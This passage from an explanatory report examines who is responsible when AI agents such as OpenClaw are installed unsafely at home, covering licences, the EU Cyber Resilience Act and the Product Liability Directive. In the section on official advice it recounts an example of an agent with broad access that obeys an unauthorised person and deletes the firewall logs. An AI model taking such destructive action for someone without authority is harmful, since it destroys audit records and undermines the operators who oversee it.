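| Malicious release under the genuine name | Registry, by requiring approval on a separate device; developer, by fixing component versions | Operator, and the developer who has to investigate |
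| Malicious skill | Marketplace, by refusing or removing it | Operator |
| Harmful action by a genuine agent | Developer, by limiting access by default; operator, by granting fewer permissions | Operator |

The people responsible for a safe installation are often not the people harmed by an unsafe one. For example, Google's credits for hijacked accounts go to the advertisers, not to the people who clicked the ads.

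Operators are still responsible for choosing which accounts to connect, because a developer can't know that one mailbox holds medical letters and another only newsletters.

### What licences and documentation leave to the user

OpenClaw's developers publish it under the MIT License, a short standard text that lets anyone copy, change and sell the software. They provide it "as is", "without warranty of any kind", and accept no liability for damage.

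A licence that disclaims liability is fair to a programmer who gives away a weekend project, because a single bug could otherwise lead to a claim far larger than anything the project earned. But the same terms also cover software with a foundation, a marketplace and a very large following. A person who pastes the one-line command can easily finish the installation without opening the licence.

Documentation can also shift responsibility to users, though less formally. OpenClaw's documentation treats running commands without approval as a design choice, and its security policy assumes that users trust the skills they use. Such statements have a legitimate purpose, because every project has to tell researchers which reports it will treat as security flaws. But they also determine how much a beginner has to handle alone, and they are written in language meant for security researchers. Companies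 with paid products also leave some of this work to users. After the October breach, Cursor asked affected users to run the clean-up commands themselves.

A disclaimer works only as far as the law allows, and two European laws are about to limit it for commercial software.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for hardware and software supplied commercially in the EU, even if the maker is based elsewhere. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and its main duties begin on 11 December 2027.

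Manufacturers must now report severe security incidents and any flaw in their product that attackers are already exploiting. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, a web page about these duties, gives the deadlines:

- An early warning within 24 hours of learning about the problem.
- A fuller notification within 72 hours.
- A final report within 14 days of a fix for an exploited flaw, or within a month of the notification for a severe incident.

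The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through an online platform that was running by mid-September, according to *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026).

An incident is severe if, among other things, it has put or could put malicious code into the product or a user's systems. The attack on Cursor's marketplace came seven weeks after the duty began and appears to fit this description. The manufacturer must also tell affected users what happened and what they can do about it. If the manufacturer is too slow, the national team may tell them instead. This part of the law matters most to home users because they seldom read security news, but it works only if someone knows how to reach them.

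From December 2027, manufacturers must also supply products with secure default settings. Where it suits the product, security updates must install automatically unless the user opts out. Manufacturers must normally provide support for at least five years. Their instructions must be easy to understand and allow a secure installation, which addresses unclear documentation, one of Zheng and colleagues' three barriers.

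Another rule requires manufacturers to provide security fixes separately from new features where technically feasible. This could make waiting periods safer, because an updater could install the fixes at once and delay everything else for a day.

The rule on listing components may help less, because the machine-readable list that each manufacturer has to keep only has to include the product's direct dependencies. Axios was an indirect dependency of OpenClaw, so a list that met only the minimum would have left it out. Manufacturers also have to take reasonable care in choosing components, including free ones, which might lead them to look beyond direct dependencies.

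It is hard to say what "secure by default" will require of an agent, because that depends on the manufacturer's own risk assessment, and manufacturers of most products can check their own compliance. Fermigier (2026) pointed out in *Cyber Resilience Act* that, in September, the EU still hadn't published any harmonised standards, the technical documents that manufacturers can follow to show that they comply. A manufacturer could argue that its agent has to run commands without approval to be useful, but it would have more trouble defending keys stored in plain text, because the Act requires protection for stored data and gives encryption as an example.

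The main duties apply to software already on the market in December 2027 only if it is substantially modified after that. A feature update can count as such a modification if it increases the security risk in a way the manufacturer hadn't foreseen. Agents gain new abilities so often that many would probably meet this test within months. The reporting duties already apply to older products.

### What counts as commercial

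Free software can still fall under the Act if its supplier acts commercially, for example by using it to sell other services or by making users hand over personal data for unrelated purposes. But the manufacturer rules don't apply to free and open-source software that its maker doesn't monetise.

The Commission adopted legally non-binding guidance on this boundary on 27 July 2026, as the law firm Orrick notes in *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). According to Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source*, the 80-page document confirms that freely available open-source software is generally outside the Act unless somebody markets it commercially.

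A registry doesn't become a supplier merely by hosting other people's packages. npm and PyPI therefore don't have a manufacturer's duties for each package, even though they are often the only ones who can remove a malicious release quickly.

### The Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, gives people a right to compensation for damage caused by a defective product, and it expressly includes software. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. (A summary from the European Parliament puts the start one day later, but the EU corrected the date in May 2026.)

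The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. This would still be difficult for someone who can't read code, so the court can order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or causal link that the injured person has shown to be likely, though the company can try to rebut the presumption.

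A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The court must consider the installation instructions, the foreseeable uses and the needs of the product's intended users. A company that advertises an agent to people who have never used a terminal may therefore find it hard to defend a setup that only experts can make safe. The new rules do not apply yet, so no court has used this test on an agent under them.

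Companies can't use a contract to exclude this liability, so an "as is" clause would not defeat a claim. An attacker's involvement also doesn't reduce the company's liability if a defect contributed to the damage. But the user's own fault can reduce that liability, and a company might argue that the user had clicked through a clear warning.

The main weakness for agent users is the list of damage that counts:

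| What happens | Likely position under the directive |
|---|---|
| A defect makes the agent delete family photos | Covered, as destruction of private data |
| The same defect deletes a freelancer's client files | Not covered, because the data are professional |
| An infostealer copies passwords and leaves the originals intact | Probably not covered, because it destroys nothing |
| A thief uses those passwords to empty a bank account | Doubtful, because financial loss alone isn't on the list |

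The directive may help least with infostealers, the usual malware in campaigns against people installing agents. If a fake installer caused the harm, the genuine developer didn't make the product, so the only manufacturer the victim can sue is the criminal.

### A foundation's agent, a paid agent and a volunteer's skill

| Software | Cyber Resilience Act | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
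| OpenClaw, from a non-profit foundation | Probably the lighter duties of a steward | Probably exempt |
| Claude Code, which Anthropic sells access to | Full duties of a manufacturer | Covered |
| A free skill by a volunteer | Outside | Exempt |

Whether the OpenClaw Foundation counts as a manufacturer depends on how it earns and spends its money. If it doesn't monetise the software, or spends everything left after costs on non-profit aims, it probably isn't one. It may instead be an open-source software steward, an organisation that gives lasting support to free software meant for commercial use. Tencent and other companies have announced services based on OpenClaw, so its commercial use seems clear.

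A steward must have a written cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and report some problems. The authorities can't fine it, and it doesn't have to provide secure defaults.

The article of the Cyber Resilience Act that extends the reporting duty to stewards doesn't apply until December 2027. This date is easy to mistake because ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the stewards' duty alongside the one that manufacturers have had since September.

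Even then, stewards must report severe incidents and warn users only if the incident affects systems that the steward provides for developing the software. An attack like the one on Axios reached OpenClaw users through a third-party component, so the foundation might have no duty to warn them. The Eclipse Foundation has worked on such questions. Rybczynska (2025) wrote in *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act* that many questions remained about what stewards must do.

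A company that builds OpenClaw into a commercial product under its own name becomes the manufacturer and is liable for damage from defects in the OpenClaw code as well as in its own. Under the same rule, Anthropic would be liable for a defective free component inside Claude Code. But Anthropic first released Claude Code well before December 2026, so a court may have to decide whether a later version counts as a new product.

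A volunteer who publishes a free skill has no duties under either law. Someone who sells skills might, but the Act defines software as computer code, so it is unclear whether the Act covers the many skills that contain only instructions in ordinary language.

ClawHub is also hard to hold liable. The European Union's directive can make an online platform liable if, among other conditions, the platform lets consumers make contracts with traders and fails to identify a responsible supplier within a month. A free download from a hobbyist doesn't look like such a contract. Someone harmed by a malicious skill may therefore have a claim only against an anonymous publisher.

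### Official advice on agents

Six government agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released joint guidance on AI agents on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) tells readers never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information.

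The agencies wrote the document for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, not for households. Some of its examples would be familiar at home, such as an email assistant that can write to any inbox. In another example, an organisation lets an agent install updates and gives it wide access to files. Someone without the authority to do so then asks the agent to install a security patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. The agencies' remedies, such as continuous monitoring and regular access reviews, are meant for readers with security staff.

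Taken literally, the advice would also rule out many of the tasks people want an agent for. A personal mailbox usually contains sensitive information, so the advice would exclude even the email agent that can only read and label messages. That may be right for a ministry, but households would probably find advice on reducing the risk more useful than advice that most agent users have already decided to ignore.

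China's national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT/CC, issued an alert that OpenClaw poses serious security risks, according to Zheng and colleagues. They don't say whom the alert addressed, so it is unclear whether it included any steps for households. A separate Chinese measure in March 2026 applied to organisations, restricting the use of OpenClaw on office computers in state-run companies and government agencies.

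Home users have had more practical help from warnings about particular scams, such as ThaiCERT's advice on sponsored search results.

### Should developers carry more of the burden?

Zheng and colleagues argue that protection must not be reserved for experts and that designers have to plan for ordinary users from the start. EU lawmakers justified the Cyber Resilience Act on similar grounds, saying that users often lack the information to choose secure products or use them safely.

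Simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose a developer needs 200 hours to build and test a safer default, and that 100,000 operators could each make the same change by hand in ten minutes. The total for the operators is:

100,000 × 10 ÷ 60 ≈ 16,700 hours

These figures are invented, but the developer's advantage grows with every new user. Some operators would also spend the time and still fail, as some did in the Aegis4All trial even with a tool to guide them. The advantage disappears if the new default interrupts people so often that most switch it off, so the advantage is greatest for settings that nobody notices, such as one that stops other computers from reaching the control panel.

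Objections to strict duties come mainly from free-software developers. When the EU proposed the Act in 2022, the French free-software site LinuxFr.org warned that it threatened the future of free software. TechRadar's *Open source foundations unite on common standards for EU’s Cyber Resilience Act* reports that critics of the draft also feared it would deter developers from releasing their work. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, wanted the Commission's guidance to define free and open-source software more broadly. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* lists this among the recommendations reflected in the final version.

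The lawmakers accepted much of this argument. The liability rules exempt non-commercial free software so as not to hamper innovation or research, according to the recitals in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. Fermigier concludes that the final Act and the guidance spare individual contributors and projects that nobody makes money from. The original fear was reasonable, but it is much less so under the current law.

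Closed platforms are a more lasting concern. A large company can pay for lawyers, audits and certificates, while a small project may stop offering its software in Europe. Users would then have fewer alternatives to the big companies' agents and app stores. Snell's view of Macs and iPhones shows that informed people can choose to give up some security for the freedom to install anything, but a beginner who installs OpenClaw today hasn't necessarily made that choice.

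Full liability could also lead the OpenClaw Foundation to withdraw its official installer to avoid claims. People would still look for the software, and they might find repackaged copies like those that carried the Axios malware. A narrower legal duty to make the default settings safe and publish prompt warnings would avoid much of this risk. It would also cost the foundation far less than paying for every loss, because the foundation already controls the installer and the default settings.

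Companies that profit from free software could pay for more of the checking. The Cyber Resilience Act allows the Commission to set up voluntary security attestation programmes, in which someone other than the volunteers could pay for an assessment of their work. A company that sells a product based on OpenClaw could then pay for a review that also benefits people who use the free version. Fermigier reported in September that no such programme existed yet.
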